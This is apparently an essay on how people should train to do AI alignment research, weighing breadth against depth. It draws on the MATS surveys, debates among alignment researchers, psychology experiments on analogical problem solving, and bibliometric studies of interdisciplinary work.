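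Employers also mostly want people who can carry out experiments. Ryan Kidd helps run MATS, a large programme that pairs newcomers to alignment with experienced mentors. In *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview with The Cognitive Revolution, he describes a survey of 31 laboratory heads and hiring managers. He and his colleagues sorted researchers into "connectors", who turn theoretical arguments into new lines of experiment, "iterators", who develop those lines, and "amplifiers", who manage and support research teams. Most of the jobs are for iterators. Organisations seldom hire connectors, the closest match for the theorists Wentworth has in mind. Kidd thinks good connectors are already well known and tend to lead their own organisations.

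Hiring is a poor guide to what a field lacks, though. Wentworth complains in *The Field of AI Alignment* that funders reward visible progress, so a researcher who picks an easy problem keeps getting grants while one who picks a hard problem gives up or runs out of money. If he is right, a shortage of good theorists would not show up in job advertisements. The survey is still useful career information for his readers, because someone who spends five years studying many fields may then have to find their own funding.

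MATS has settled on a compromise it calls the T-model of research. The upright of the T is depth, meaning thorough understanding of one specialty and enough technical ability to do new work in it. The crossbar is breadth, meaning familiarity with the main approaches to AI safety and a toolbox of theorems and knowledge from different subfields. MATS also includes good judgement about what to work on, which it has variously called epistemology, originality or taste. Its idea of breadth is narrower than Wentworth's, since much of it consists of knowing other parts of AI safety rather than physics or economics. After the winter programme of 2023–24, participants rated their own improvement at 1.9 points out of ten for breadth, 1.5 for depth and 1.4 for taste. These are self-assessments with no comparison group, so they mainly suggest that a few months of mentoring need not sacrifice breadth.

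With the previous section's made-up numbers, a researcher has time to study five fields deeply, each with a 5 percent chance of helping, or twenty fields shallowly. A T-shaped researcher could study one field deeply and sixteen shallowly.

| Chance that each shallow field helps | Five deep | Twenty shallow | One deep, sixteen shallow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 23% | 18% | 19% |
| 2% | 23% | 33% | 31% |

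*(Illustrative numbers, not estimates.)*

The T-shape always falls between the other two, so in this calculation it only protects against choosing the worse of them. It can beat both if depth in one field makes a person better at using the others, for instance by teaching them how models go wrong. In the second row, depth would only need to raise the chance for each shallow field from 2 percent to about 2.2 percent. The grammar example makes an effect of that size plausible, but nobody has measured it.

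### Judgement, originality and staying confused

Some alignment researchers think the field is short of people with the right personal qualities more than people who have studied the right subjects. The reader of the post-mortem who doubted that the work calls for a physicist's kind of intelligence listed several of these qualities. A theorist in a field without agreed standards has to judge for themselves what makes sense, form new concepts, and move easily between small details and the overall structure. They also have to believe that they can do better than everyone who has tried so far. The reader considers a willingness to remain confused the most important quality. Einstein took about ten years to get from his first inkling of special relativity to the theory, and nearly gave up many times, including in the week before he found it. Few people will go that long without results, money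 or encouragement unless the question obsesses them. The reader would therefore advise against putting physics postdocs in a room and hoping for progress.

Another reader replied that all the examples were successes. If a thousand scientists were obsessed with hard questions and ten found answers, all ten would have been obsessed, but obsession would still have failed 99 percent of the time. It is also unclear whether anyone can become obsessed on purpose. This reader accepted that the listed qualities might be enough for a moderately clever person, but wanted people who tried this to know that it would probably not work out.

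The fullest advice from this side comes from TsviBT (Tsvi Benson-Tilsen), who spent about a decade on the core problem of how to design an AI that does what people want. TsviBT suggests reading some of Eliezer Yudkowsky's less mathematical writing on alignment, and then "not reading very much more". The field has not stated its own problems well, so a newcomer can't look them up. TsviBT's limit applies to the alignment literature, not to studying physics or biology, but following the advice would still mean putting effort into something quite different from working through a reading list.

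TsviBT wants newcomers to spend much of their time on a game called Builder/Breaker, in which the builder proposes a way to make a useful and safe AI and the breaker looks for the fundamental reason it can't work. Beginners should mostly use complete proposals, because someone who works on one component can easily assume that the hard part lies in another. TsviBT recommends starting by breaking five proposals, and playing five or ten times as much as people otherwise would. After each failure, the player should try out a much more general conclusion and then argue against that too. For example, someone who decides after some thought that a chess program is too simple to be relevant should consider whether anything that isn't like a mind can teach them much about minds.

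That last suggestion is a problem for Wentworth's approach, since Wentworth's favourite sources include boxes of gas and bacteria. If TsviBT's generalisation holds, most models in a large library drawn from physics and engineering will be too unlike minds to help. TsviBT sees some value in the kind of mathematical theory Wentworth does. In the comments, TsviBT compares alignment to getting to the moon starting from the technology of ancient Greece. In this analogy, most theoretical work on agents is like mathematicians playing around, which would eventually lead to calculus and then to calculating rocket trajectories, but would take a very long time. TsviBT thinks some faster approach exists but doesn't know what it is.

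TsviBT says the advice comes without evidence, and doesn't know whether mentoring people this way has succeeded. TsviBT guesses that a proper test would require paying newcomers to investigate from scratch for one to four years. A cheaper version, which TsviBT has suggested to about ten people, is to take some other job and spend five hours a week on original alignment research. TsviBT suspects that in practice people adopt their employer's opinions and lose the motivation or spare energy for the research.

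Builder/Breaker and a large library are also more compatible than the two sets of advice suggest. A player has to think of proposals and of ways they could fail, and a large library can help with both. For example, someone who knows about thermostats would quickly see the weakness in a safety scheme that watches for correlations between what an AI does and some harmful outcome. Players without that background might also find the flaw, but they would have to work it out themselves.

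### Studying only what a problem demands

A simpler alternative to a syllabus is to choose a problem and learn whatever it requires. The interpretability mentor recommends this, and Wentworth comes close to it. He writes at the end of the *Study Guide* that he studied most of the subjects on his list because they were relevant to some problem he was interested in, so the list grew out of many separate projects.

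This approach works well when it is clear what the problem requires. Someone whose program runs too slowly soon finds out that they need to study algorithms. But when the missing tool comes from an unexpected field, the problem gives no sign of which field to study, and Wentworth's case for breadth rests on problems of that kind. Working on several unrelated problems partly solves this, since each one requires different subjects. It is probably the most realistic way to learn many fields, though someone who does it is no longer studying only what alignment requires.

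One participant in the discussion of the post-mortem goes further and tries to write the textbook on a subject before reading one, looking at existing material only when stuck. The participant admits this is slow, but it gives practice at original thinking on problems that are hard but not hopeless. Another participant objected that this is impossible in mathematics, where a single chapter may contain several people's life's work. They can both be right, since someone who rediscovers two chapters of a twenty-chapter textbook learns something about discovery that reading the whole book doesn't teach, but ends up knowing less mathematics than someone who read it all.

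Taste is another quality that people may learn mainly by working. The interpretability mentor defines it broadly as the judgement behind every open-ended decision in a project, including which anomaly to pursue and when to stop. The mentor thinks talent matters but most taste comes from experience. It develops slowly because a researcher may wait months to find out whether an idea was good, and researchers usually become confident in their judgement long before it is accurate. The mentor adds that taste often transfers poorly from other fields, so a background in physics may not help newcomers judge which alignment problems are promising, though it may still give them models to try.

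### Objections to the post-mortem

Wentworth's best-known argument for recruiting physicists, *The Field of AI Alignment*, was criticized for its facts as well as its tone. In it, he blames the field's recruiting on student clubs in the effective altruism movement, which he says bring in fairly typical science undergraduates from fairly typical universities. A later reviewer replied that he was wrong about several things anyone could check, including the technical background of MATS participants.

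The reviewer has a good case on that point. In the winter before the post-mortem, MATS accepted 15 percent of 429 applicants to its main research phase, and 28 percent of those accepted had a PhD or were studying for one. The programme has since become much harder to enter. Applications rose roughly twentyfold in three years, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, and MATS reports about 2,200 applicants for about 120 places in summer 2026. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that the median participant is 27, about 15 percent already have a PhD, and a fifth have no degree yet. These are not typical undergraduates, but the figures cover one selective programme, and Wentworth was describing the whole field's intake.

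They also don't refute his main claim, which was about general technical knowledge. He had already written that a doctorate in physics gives people much more of it than one in almost any other subject, including machine learning. MATS was selecting partly for execution, as measured by a programming test. That same winter, 40 percent of the people it accepted had perfect scores on the test, compared with 15 percent of applicants who took it. A participant could do very well on it without knowing any statistical mechanics.

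The same reviewer repeated the alignment researcher Leo Gao's point that in many fields most work is poor, often predictably so, and a few people do good work anyway. If so, a low average is weak evidence about whether alignment is in trouble. Another reviewer dismissed the post as armchair psychology about why other people disagree with its author, and saw nothing insightful in the advice to recruit cleverer people. Wentworth had apologised in the post for speculating about other researchers' thinking. He argued that a fair version would have run to hundreds of pages.

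One of the organisers of ILIAD, the theory conference Wentworth had praised, was also uncomfortable with the post. The organiser believes that mathematical theory is neglected and may prove crucial, but called the blanket dismissal of other work silly and expects any theory that succeeds to do so by engaging with ordinary experiments. Another theorist agreed that experimental safety research is valuable but argued that an extra researcher would now contribute more in theory, because so few people work on it. This is a better argument for Wentworth's recommendation than his own, since it doesn't assume that most of the field is wasting its time.

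A more sympathetic reviewer liked Wentworth's description of how people flinch away from hard problems, but disagreed with his remedy. The reviewer thinks people with well-developed curiosity and research taste can do great alignment work by following them, without aiming directly at a solution, and that it may even be counterproductive to treat alignment as one big problem to solve rather than as a science to develop. On this view, a researcher shouldn't choose subjects by asking which are likely to contain the missing tool. Wentworth similarly advises following whatever seems interesting, but he wants the reader to have applications in mind.

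### Where the positions part

Much of the disagreement is about whether recognition or execution is the bottleneck. Let *r* be the chance that a researcher recognises the right model for a problem, and *e* the chance that they can then carry out the work. The chance of success is *r* × *e*. If *r* is 0.1 and *e* is 0.8, perfect execution would raise the chance of success only from 8 percent to 10 percent, while perfect recognition would raise it to 80 percent. Swapping the two values reverses the conclusion. Wentworth thinks alignment theory resembles the first case, and experimental researchers are more often in the second. Many real problems need a lot of both. In 1912 Einstein asked his mathematician friend Marcel Grossmann for help with the geometry of general relativity, and apparently had the right kind about a day later, but he then worked on the theory until late 1915. Kidd expects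 AI tools to keep reducing the technical skill that safety research requires. That would move more problems towards the first case, unless the tools become equally good at recognition.

The positions also differ on whether distant analogies yield good ideas. A near analogy compares a problem with a case from the same or a similar field, as when one interpretability researcher reuses another's method. A distant analogy draws on a very different field, as when someone compares a neural network to a market. Wentworth expects distant analogies to matter because other researchers have already tried the near ones. TsviBT's doubts about chess programs suggest that most distant analogies will mislead. The answer probably depends on how quickly a researcher can reject a bad analogy. Mathematicians can usually do so quickly, but in alignment theory a researcher can spend years on a bad analogy, and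 someone who knows the source field deeply is best placed to abandon it early.

Finally, they disagree about whether recognition can be trained. If exercises in spotting models can teach it directly, Wentworth's programme of study makes sense for a wide range of newcomers. If it appears only after years of work in one field, newcomers should specialise first and broaden later. If it mostly reflects talent or temperament, the alignment field should spend its money on finding the right people and supporting them while they are confused. Watching successful researchers can't separate these possibilities, because they tend to have studied a lot, worked for a long time and been unusual to begin with. A controlled experiment could separate them by teaching the same models to similar groups of people, training only some of the groups to look for new uses, and then giving everyone an unfamiliar problem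 without mentioning the models.

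## Whether knowing a model makes people notice where it fits

Since the late 1970s, psychologists have run experiments in which they teach people the solution to one problem, give them a second problem that the same idea would solve, and see who makes the connection without a hint. The results bear on the last premise in the argument for breadth, that people who have a frame will often notice when it fits.

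### The fortress and the tumour

*Analogical Problem Solving* (Gick and Holyoak, 1980) uses a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that no surgeon can remove. A ray strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue on the way in, while a weak ray would harm neither. Hardly anybody thinks of the best answer, which is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

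Some of the students first read a story about a general who wants to capture a fortress. The many roads to it are mined so that small groups can pass but a large force would set off the mines. The general splits up the army and sends the groups down different roads so that they all arrive together. When the experimenters suggested using the story, 76 percent of 47 students proposed converging rays, at least in part. Only 8 percent of 50 students who had read no story did so.

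To find out whether students would think of the story by themselves, Gick and Holyoak disguised it as part of a memory test. They had 27 students memorise the fortress story and two irrelevant ones, about wine merchants and identical twins. After a short break, the students got the tumour puzzle. Twelve also got a hint that one of the stories might help, and 11 of them solved it. Of the 15 without the hint, only three solved it, and two of those gave partial answers and said they hadn't considered the stories.

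| What the students had | Students | Proposed converging rays |
|---|---|---|
| No story | 50 | 8% |
| Three stories, no hint | 15 | 20% |
| Fortress story alone, no hint | 17 | 41% |
| Three stories, with a hint | 12 | 92% |

The students without the hint still remembered the story, recalling on average about 34 of its 43 statements, slightly more than the other group. The hint didn't identify the useful story or explain how to use it, so the students who got it had to do both themselves, and nearly all of them managed. The others didn't recognize that the story applied. A version of the test described in Pedone (2001) shows this in individuals by giving everybody a second attempt after a hint. Someone who succeeds only the second time must have had the story in memory and been able to apply it.

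These figures give a rough estimate of how often students noticed the connection. Let *r* be the chance of noticing, and suppose that students who notice succeed 92 percent of the time and that the rest succeed 8 percent of the time, like those who read no story. Then

0.92*r* + 0.08(1 − *r*) = 0.20

which gives *r* ≈ 0.14, or about one student in seven. The same calculation for the students who had read only the fortress story, 76 percent of whom had solved the puzzle by the end, gives about one in two. If that difference is real, it is bad news for anyone with a large library, because every model in it competes for attention with all the others. But the groups were small and the difference in success rates was not statistically significant. The fortress story also came second of the three, where it may have been harder to bring to mind.

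Gick and Holyoak tested whether students would do better if they already had the tumour problem in mind when they read the fortress story. Twenty students worked on the problem for ten minutes, read and recalled the story, then returned to the problem. Two had solved it before the story, seven more solved it straight afterwards, and another six solved it only after a hint. So a researcher who reads a textbook with an unsolved problem in mind could still miss the answer.

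Other psychologists have found the same gap many times. Novick and Holyoak (1991) list eight earlier papers reporting that people do better with a hint, and call this the "modal finding". Bauernschmidt replicated it in a Purdue University thesis, *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) say that typically about 10 percent of people solve the tumour puzzle with no story, 30 percent with a story, and 75 percent with a story and a hint.

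### What carries over in an analogy

The psychologist Dedre Gentner developed the standard account of what people do once they have noticed a connection. In *Structure-Mapping* (1983), she proposed that people drawing an analogy match the relations in one situation with those in another and mostly ignore what the objects are like. In the fortress story, the objects match up as follows.

| Fortress story | Tumour puzzle |
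|---|---|
| General | Doctor |
| Fortress | Tumour |
| Army | Rays |
| Small groups of soldiers | Weak rays |
| Roads | Directions of approach through the body |

The analogy depends on relations that the fortress and the tumour share, so it doesn't matter that one is made of stone and the other of cells. In both cases the target sits in the middle of something, overcoming it takes the full force, and the full force can't go in along one path. Together, these facts are the reason for splitting the force. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), an overview for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, reports that people prefer to match whole systems of relations connected by causes or mathematics over relations that stand alone. They then fill in whatever the new situation lacks. The general divided the army and had the groups converge, so the doctor should divide the rays and have them converge too.

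The story and the puzzle don't match perfectly, because the mines would blow up the army, whereas the rays would themselves damage the tissue. This mismatch disappears if the student thinks of both situations slightly more abstractly, as cases where something prevents a direct attack at full strength. Gick and Holyoak suggest that the most useful level of abstraction is the one at which the two situations correspond best. Too much detail brings in irrelevant differences, and too little leaves nothing the student can use. One student, who had read a version where the general uses a single unguarded road, concluded only that the general had extra information and that perhaps the doctor needed some too.

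People also have to remember why a solution works. Gick and Holyoak wrote another story in which the general has to put on a parade that the whole country can see at once. He again splits up his troops and sends them down the same roads, and the wording of this part is almost unchanged, but there is no enemy to overcome and the groups don't need to meet. Even with a hint, only 49 percent of the students who read this story proposed converging rays, compared with 76 percent of those who read the fortress story. Someone who has skimmed a subject and remembers a technique but not why it works is in much the same position as the students who read about the parade.

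A borrowed solution can also keep people from thinking of better ones. Students who had read the fortress story proposed an average of 1.2 other solutions to the puzzle, while those with no story proposed 2.1. Among the students with no story, 28 percent suggested shielding the healthy tissue or making it less sensitive, compared with 2 percent of the fortress readers. In an earlier experiment, ten students read a misleading story in which the general dug a tunnel under the mines. Eight of them then proposed some kind of operation on the patient, although the puzzle rules out operating. Five of the ten students with no story did too. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that a model can lead people to propose a solution that the problem explicitly rules out.

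### Why distant analogies are hard to notice

Recognition isn't always this poor. Holyoak and Koh tested 21 psychology students whose textbook explained the tumour puzzle and its solution. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students came to a laboratory and got a new problem, with no hint that it was related to their course. In the problem, the filament of an expensive lightbulb has broken. A laser strong enough to mend it would shatter the glass, and a weaker one would do nothing. Of these students, 81 percent thought of aiming several weak lasers from different directions, compared with one of the ten students whose textbooks didn't cover the tumour puzzle.

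This is the most encouraging result for a shallow library of models, because the students had spent very little time on the model and still recognised a use for it days later. But the two problems are very alike, since both have a target inside something fragile, and a laser is much more like an X-ray than an army is.

Holyoak and Koh then swapped the problems, using the lightbulb as the story and the tumour as the puzzle, and varied the story in two ways. Some students read about lasers and others about ultrasound, which doesn't affect whether the solution works. Students also read either that a strong beam would break the glass or that no single machine was powerful enough. The second change matters because a shortage of power is a different reason for using several machines. Each version had 15 or 16 readers.

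| Version of the lightbulb story | Solved the tumour puzzle before a hint | Solved it by the end |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, fragile glass | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, fragile glass | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, not enough power | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, not enough power | 13% | 47% |

When the glass was fragile, replacing the laser with ultrasound nearly halved the number of students who solved the puzzle unaided, but it didn't lower the number who solved it with a hint. Students could use the ultrasound story just as well, but were less likely to think of it on their own. Changing the reason for the solution meant fewer students solved the puzzle both before and after the hint.

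Holyoak and Koh explain this by supposing that each feature of a new problem slightly activates every memory that shares it, and that a memory comes to mind when its total activation is high enough. A distant analogy shares few obvious features with the problem, so people usually think of memories that look more relevant instead. For example, someone studying a neural network will think of other neural networks before they think of a box of gas.

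This result suggests that Wentworth is relying on the analogies people are least likely to notice. It also supports his claim that distant analogies often remain untried, since other researchers will have missed them too. Anyone who learned to look past the surface details of a problem would have an advantage. His case therefore depends more on whether people can learn this than on how many models they know.

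### Two examples are better than one

Gick and Holyoak (1983), in *Schema induction and analogical transfer*, found that comparing two stories with the same solution helped students solve a new problem. Some students read two matching stories, such as the fortress story and one about a fire that people put out by throwing water from all sides at once. Others read one of these and an unrelated story. All of them wrote down how their two stories were similar, then tried the tumour puzzle. The students with matching stories did better both before and after a hint.

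Comparison helps because it removes the details. An army and a bucket of water have little in common except their role in the solution, so a student who compares the stories is left with something like "use many small forces from different directions when one large force won't work". Psychologists call this pattern a schema. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that people who state the pattern well are also more likely to use it. That could be partly because more able students are better at both.

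Stating the principle helps further. In one of the 1983 experiments, 143 students read two matching stories, and about half of them also read a sentence at the end of each story giving the general rule. Without a hint, 62 percent of those who read the rule solved the puzzle, compared with 40 percent of those who didn't. An online replication in 2018, with 175 people, found the same pattern at lower rates, 39 percent and 14 percent. In the replication, most people who had read both the solution and the principle twice still failed to use them a few minutes later.

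Negotiation training is a more practical test. In *Analogical encoding facilitates knowledge transfer in negotiation* (1999), Jeffrey Loewenstein, Leigh Thompson and Dedre Gentner gave management students two short business cases that used the same bargaining strategy. Some students compared the cases, and others considered each one separately. Those who compared them were nearly three times as likely to use the strategy in a negotiation afterwards. However, the negotiation followed soon after the training, and Catrambone and Holyoak point out that most experiments on comparison test people immediately.

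Comparing examples can also help people recall something they learned long ago and never compared with anything. In *Reviving inert knowledge*, Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009) found that comparing two examples of a principle helped people remember earlier events that had followed it. They note that people are ordinarily reminded mostly of events with similar characters and settings. In a variation on the tumour experiment, people who compared two unsolved problems were more likely to recall a story they had read earlier, but solving the same problems one at a time didn't help. A researcher who is stuck may therefore gain more from finding a second problem with the same difficulty and comparing the two than from rereading old textbooks.

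A student who takes twenty courses and meets each model once, with one kind of example, has probably learned many models that won't come to mind. If the student instead meets equilibrium in mechanics, chemistry and economics, they have compared three quite different cases, perhaps without meaning to. This favours studying many fields over working on a single kind of system for years, as long as the fields overlap enough for the same models to recur. The second exposure to a model is also likely to matter more than the first. The need to compare cases may be why the pure mathematics reader of the *Study Guide* had to meet an idea in several places before it became a general concept.

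### How experts sort problems

In the lightbulb experiments, students could learn a solution in a few minutes. Scientific models take longer to learn, and people may need to know a subject well before they can see which problems are alike. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) asked eight physics doctoral students and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook mechanics problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers. The undergraduates had just finished a semester of mechanics.

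Both groups made between eight and nine piles on average, but the undergraduates sorted by appearance. All eight put together two problems about rotating discs, and seven put together two about blocks on a slope. The doctoral students sorted by physical law. Six of the eight put together two problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved with conservation of energy. The doctoral students took longer, at about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30, apparently because identifying the law was extra work, at least the first time.

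Chi and colleagues checked this with 20 new problems, including pairs with nearly identical wording that needed different physical laws. A student with one mechanics course sorted the problems by the objects involved, and a physics professor sorted nearly all of them by law. A fourth-year physics student also used laws but still separated, for example, force problems with springs from other force problems. These results come from single individuals, so they only illustrate the trend.

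The undergraduates matter most for the breadth argument because they had just had the kind of first exposure that Wentworth thinks supplies most of a subject's frames. They grouped the problems by objects such as slopes and discs. Someone who thinks of conservation of energy as a way to deal with blocks on slopes seems unlikely to think of it when faced with a problem outside physics. On this evidence, people need some depth in a subject even to recognize where its ideas apply, as the grammar enthusiast's experience with computer security also suggested.

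Sixteen people are not many, though, and later work suggests that beginners do better than that study found. In *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task* (2016), Mason and Singh gave similar problems to three introductory classes, each with more than a hundred students. Many students chose categories that experts, but no novices, had used in the earlier study. In a companion paper, *Categorization of Mechanics Problems by Students in Large Introductory Physics Courses* (2016), they chose not to run statistical tests on the earlier data because the sample was so small.

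So a single course gives some people the right frame. Mason and Singh suggest that the original volunteers may have done worse because they were no longer taking physics and had forgotten some of it, while their own students were in the middle of the course. This is only partly reassuring, because anyone who studies many fields one after another will have finished most of them years ago and will be more like the volunteers than the students.

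Sorting mechanics problems tests recognition within one field. A physicist who is excellent at it might still be no better than anyone else at noticing where a model from physics fits a problem in economics. Holyoak and Koh reasonably expected experts to be better at finding analogies from other fields, because experts pay attention to the features that matter, but the sorting experiments don't test this.

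### Analogies at work

In *How Scientists Think* (1997), the psychologist Kevin Dunbar describes sitting in on the meetings of molecular biology laboratories. The researchers used analogies constantly, to form hypotheses and to work out why experiments had gone wrong. But of about a hundred analogies he recorded, only two came from outside biology. Most compared a gene or organism with another that somebody in the room had worked on. The scientists usually used distant comparisons to explain ideas they already had.

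This is strong evidence that successful research can proceed almost entirely on near analogies. It is weaker evidence that distant ones don't work, since the biologists had mostly studied biology and had few distant models to draw on. They also worked in a field with agreed methods, where the best guide to a failed experiment is usually a similar experiment. Alignment researchers who run experiments are in a similar situation, but theorists who think their field lacks basic concepts may not be. Counting analogies also treats them all as equal, when one distant analogy might be more useful than fifty near ones.

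In *Do the best design ideas (really) come from conceptually distant sources of inspiration?*, Joel Chan, Steven Dow and Christian Schunn (2015) analysed hundreds of design proposals from an online platform where people record which earlier ideas inspired them. Proposals that cited sources tended to be more creative than those that didn't, but near sources were associated with better proposals than distant ones across a dozen design challenges. This is the most direct evidence against Wentworth's preference for distant fields. But the researchers couldn't assign sources at random, so the people who cited near sources may have understood the problem better. The result also may not apply to alignment. Judges can recognise a good design quickly and may prefer ideas that look feasible, whereas a new frame for alignment could look unpromising for years and still turn out to be right.

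Other observations suggest that the tumour experiments underestimate people's ability to find useful analogies. Isabelle Blanchette and Dunbar asked people to invent analogies for a political problem about government deficits, and most of the analogies came from outside politics and economics. People can evidently draw on distant fields when they are free to use whatever they know. Students in the tumour experiments had to think of one particular story, whereas a researcher can succeed with any of several models, which favours knowing many. But nobody had to solve the deficit problem, and finding an analogy is much easier than finding one that gives you the answer. Gentner notes in a 2025 overview that researchers have disputed the older conclusion that surface features dominate what people remember.

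A student who studied a story for three minutes is also in a very different position from a researcher who has used a model for ten years. The researcher knows the model better, cares about the problem, and has months in which to understand it and be reminded of something. But the researcher also has thousands of models to search through, may have learned the right one long ago, and has no experimenter to guarantee that a fitting model exists. No experiment has followed people for long enough to show whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages.

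The benefit of a hint probably does carry over, because it depends so little on how much people know. The hint that raised the success rate from 20 to 92 percent was a single sentence suggesting that one of three stories might help. Researchers can give themselves the same hint by keeping a written list of models and trying each one on a problem. At five minutes each, sixty models would take five hours, far less than the months a theorist might otherwise spend stuck. Gick and Holyoak doubted that people could search everything they know in this way, but a list would contain much less than that. Many of the models would seem to fit a problem as vague as alignment, though, and the theorist would need to know each of those well enough to rule most of them out.

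## Whether broad or specialised researchers do more important work

Research careers last decades, while laboratory studies of analogy last from a few minutes to a few weeks. Economists and sociologists have compared broad and specialised researchers using the public record of their careers, since papers list the earlier work they draw on and patents name their inventors. They usually judge a paper's importance by how often later papers cite it, which favours work that other researchers notice and can use, whether or not it is correct. *Generating interesting scientific ideas using knowledge graphs and LLMs* adds that citations depend on the field and on social dynamics, and don't fully capture originality or practical relevance.

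### Conventional papers with a few unusual links

*Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (Uzzi et al., 2013), one of the largest studies in favour of breadth, analysed 17.9 million papers from all fields of science. It looked at which journals each paper cites together, such as a chemistry journal and a pharmacology journal, to find out how unusual each combination was.

Some pairs of journals turn up often only because both journals are large. To allow for this, Uzzi and colleagues had a computer shuffle the citations among papers, while each paper kept its original number of citations in both directions. They then compared how often a pair really occurred with how often it occurred after shuffling:

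*z* = (actual count − average shuffled count) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

Suppose two journals appear together 40 times in a year, but 100 times on average after shuffling, with a standard deviation of 15. Then *z* is −4, which makes the pair atypical. In 1980 the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* had a *z* of 21.55 with *Experientia*, a very ordinary pairing, and a *z* of −17.67 with *Life Sciences*, an atypical one.

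A paper that cites 30 different journals contains 435 pairs of journals, so each paper has a range of scores. Uzzi and colleagues used the median to measure how conventional the paper was overall. They also used the tenth percentile, the score that a tenth of the pairs fall below. If the tenth percentile was negative, at least a tenth of the paper's pairs were rarer than expected by chance. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 percent most cited after eight years.

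| Papers from 1990 to 2000 | At least a tenth of pairs atypical | Fewer than a tenth atypical |
|---|---|---|
| More conventional half | 9.11% were hits | 5.82% |
| Less conventional half | 5.33% | 2.05% |

The most successful papers combined a very conventional core with a few unusual links. Even the "less conventional" half was mostly ordinary, since fewer than 3 percent of papers in the 1990s had a median below zero. Success was most common among papers that were more conventional than about 85 to 95 percent of the others.

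There are at least two explanations for this. Authors who know a field well may be better at seeing where an imported idea would help. Or readers may accept a strange idea more easily when it comes with familiar material. Uzzi and colleagues mention that Newton presented his laws of gravitation using accepted geometry, although calculus had been important in reaching them. If the second explanation is right, we can learn more from the conventional core about how to present an idea than about how to find one.

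The study measures the breadth of papers, not of people. A chemist with narrow interests could write a broad paper after a single conversation with a biologist, and papers with three or more authors had atypical links more often than solo papers. Combining fields also isn't always unusual. In the 1990s, only 40 percent of journal pairs from different disciplines were rarer than chance would predict. *Benefits and detriments of interdisciplinarity on early career scientists' performance* gives the example of cognitive psychology, which may draw on biology, linguistics and computer science without producing a new combination, because researchers linked those subjects in the 1970s. A theorist who learns two subjects often studied together may gain useful knowledge but not much of the advantage Wentworth expects from rare combinations.

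### Outsiders who bring their own tools

Shi and Evans (2023), in *Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact*, came closer to studying the researchers themselves. They used 19.9 million biomedical papers, about 541,000 physics papers and 6.5 million American patents. They built a model from earlier work to predict which keywords, and which cited journals, would appear together the following year. A paper counts as surprising if the model gave its combination of keywords or journals a low probability.

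Biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of journals were about four times as likely as a random paper to be among the 10 percent most cited of their year. Those with the most surprising keywords were twice as likely. Papers that were highly surprising in both ways were about five times as likely, so nearly half of them were in the top 10 percent.

Shi and Evans then looked at three possible sources of surprising work. A researcher's career could span journals that rarely go together, a team could bring together people from unrelated backgrounds, or researchers could publish in a journal far from their usual ones, which Shi and Evans call an expedition. The most surprising expeditions were 3.5 times as likely as random papers to be hits. The chance of a hit rose only gradually with the breadth of a researcher's career, and expeditions did well even when the researchers had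 quite narrow careers.

This supports Wentworth's claim that useful tools often come from other fields, but gives weaker support to his advice that one person should study many fields. A researcher who writes about neural networks after fifteen years in statistical mechanics is making an expedition into another field, whereas someone who has taken one course in each of fifteen subjects has an unusual education but may have no home field. On this evidence, recruiting physicists looks more promising than giving newcomers a long reading list.

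Shi and Evans say they haven't tested whether expeditions cause success. They also studied only papers that had passed peer review, so the failures are missing. If researchers tried 1,000 ideas close to their own field and 1,000 distant ones, and journals accepted half of the near ones but only a tenth of the distant ones, such a study would omit 500 of the near ideas and 900 of the distant ones.

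| | Near ideas | Distant ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Published | 500 | 100 |
| Hits among published papers | 10% | 35% |
| Hits per 1,000 attempts | 50 | 35 |

*(The acceptance rates are made up.)*

The published papers that use distant ideas do 3.5 times as well as those that use near ones, but someone choosing what to try would do better with a near idea because distant ideas are accepted less often. If distant ideas were accepted somewhat more often, they would be the better choice. Nobody can settle this from published papers alone, because abandoned ideas seldom leave a record.

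### Who solves problems that specialists could not

Research contests record some of the failures too. Companies post scientific problems on the website InnoCentive and offer a prize to anyone who solves them. Jeppesen and Lakhani (2009) studied 166 of these problems from 26 firms in *Marginality and Problem Solving Effectiveness in Broadcast Search*. Company scientists had already failed to solve most of them, sometimes after years of work. Outsiders solved 49 of the 166.

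One research laboratory didn't understand the toxicological significance of a pathology it had observed, even after consulting specialists. A protein crystallographer, who wouldn't normally work on toxicology, solved the problem with methods common in her own field. Wentworth would expect this to happen when a field's own tools have failed.

Jeppesen and Lakhani surveyed people who had submitted solutions and got 320 usable replies, including 39 from winners. Respondents rated the problem on a scale from 1 (inside their field of expertise) to 7 (outside it). They estimate that each step away from the solver's own field raised the odds of winning by 3.3 percent, a small effect that is only just distinguishable from chance. Solvers who had listed fewer scientific interests when they joined the site were slightly more likely to win, though this result is also statistically weak. So the successful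 outsiders seem to have been specialists in other fields more often than generalists.

Nearly three-quarters of winners said their solution was based at least in part on one that they or somebody else had already developed. This fits the idea of a library of models, but the losers gave similar answers. Winners spent an average of 112 hours on their solutions, compared with 33 for the rest, so carrying out the idea clearly took work.

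The main weakness of Jeppesen and Lakhani's study is that people chose which problems to enter. A crystallographer who reads about a toxicology problem and sees no connection to her work never submits anything. The entrants from distant fields had therefore already seen a connection, and the study doesn't show how many others missed a solution they could have provided. Women were less likely than men to submit a solution but more likely to win if they did, perhaps because they entered only when they were confident. The same could be true of people from distant fields. Jeppesen and Lakhani also caution that they expect success to fall when a solver's field is too far from the problem.

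### The cost of moving away from past work

Researchers who move far from their past work usually do worse. Ryan Hill, Dashun Wang, Benjamin Jones and colleagues reported this in *Nature* in 2025, after studying millions of papers and patents, and called it the pivot penalty. They scored each paper by comparing the journals it cites with those the researcher cited before, from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for no overlap. Citations to the new work fall steeply as the score rises. The penalty has grown over the past five decades, and it also affected scientists who moved into research on COVID-19.

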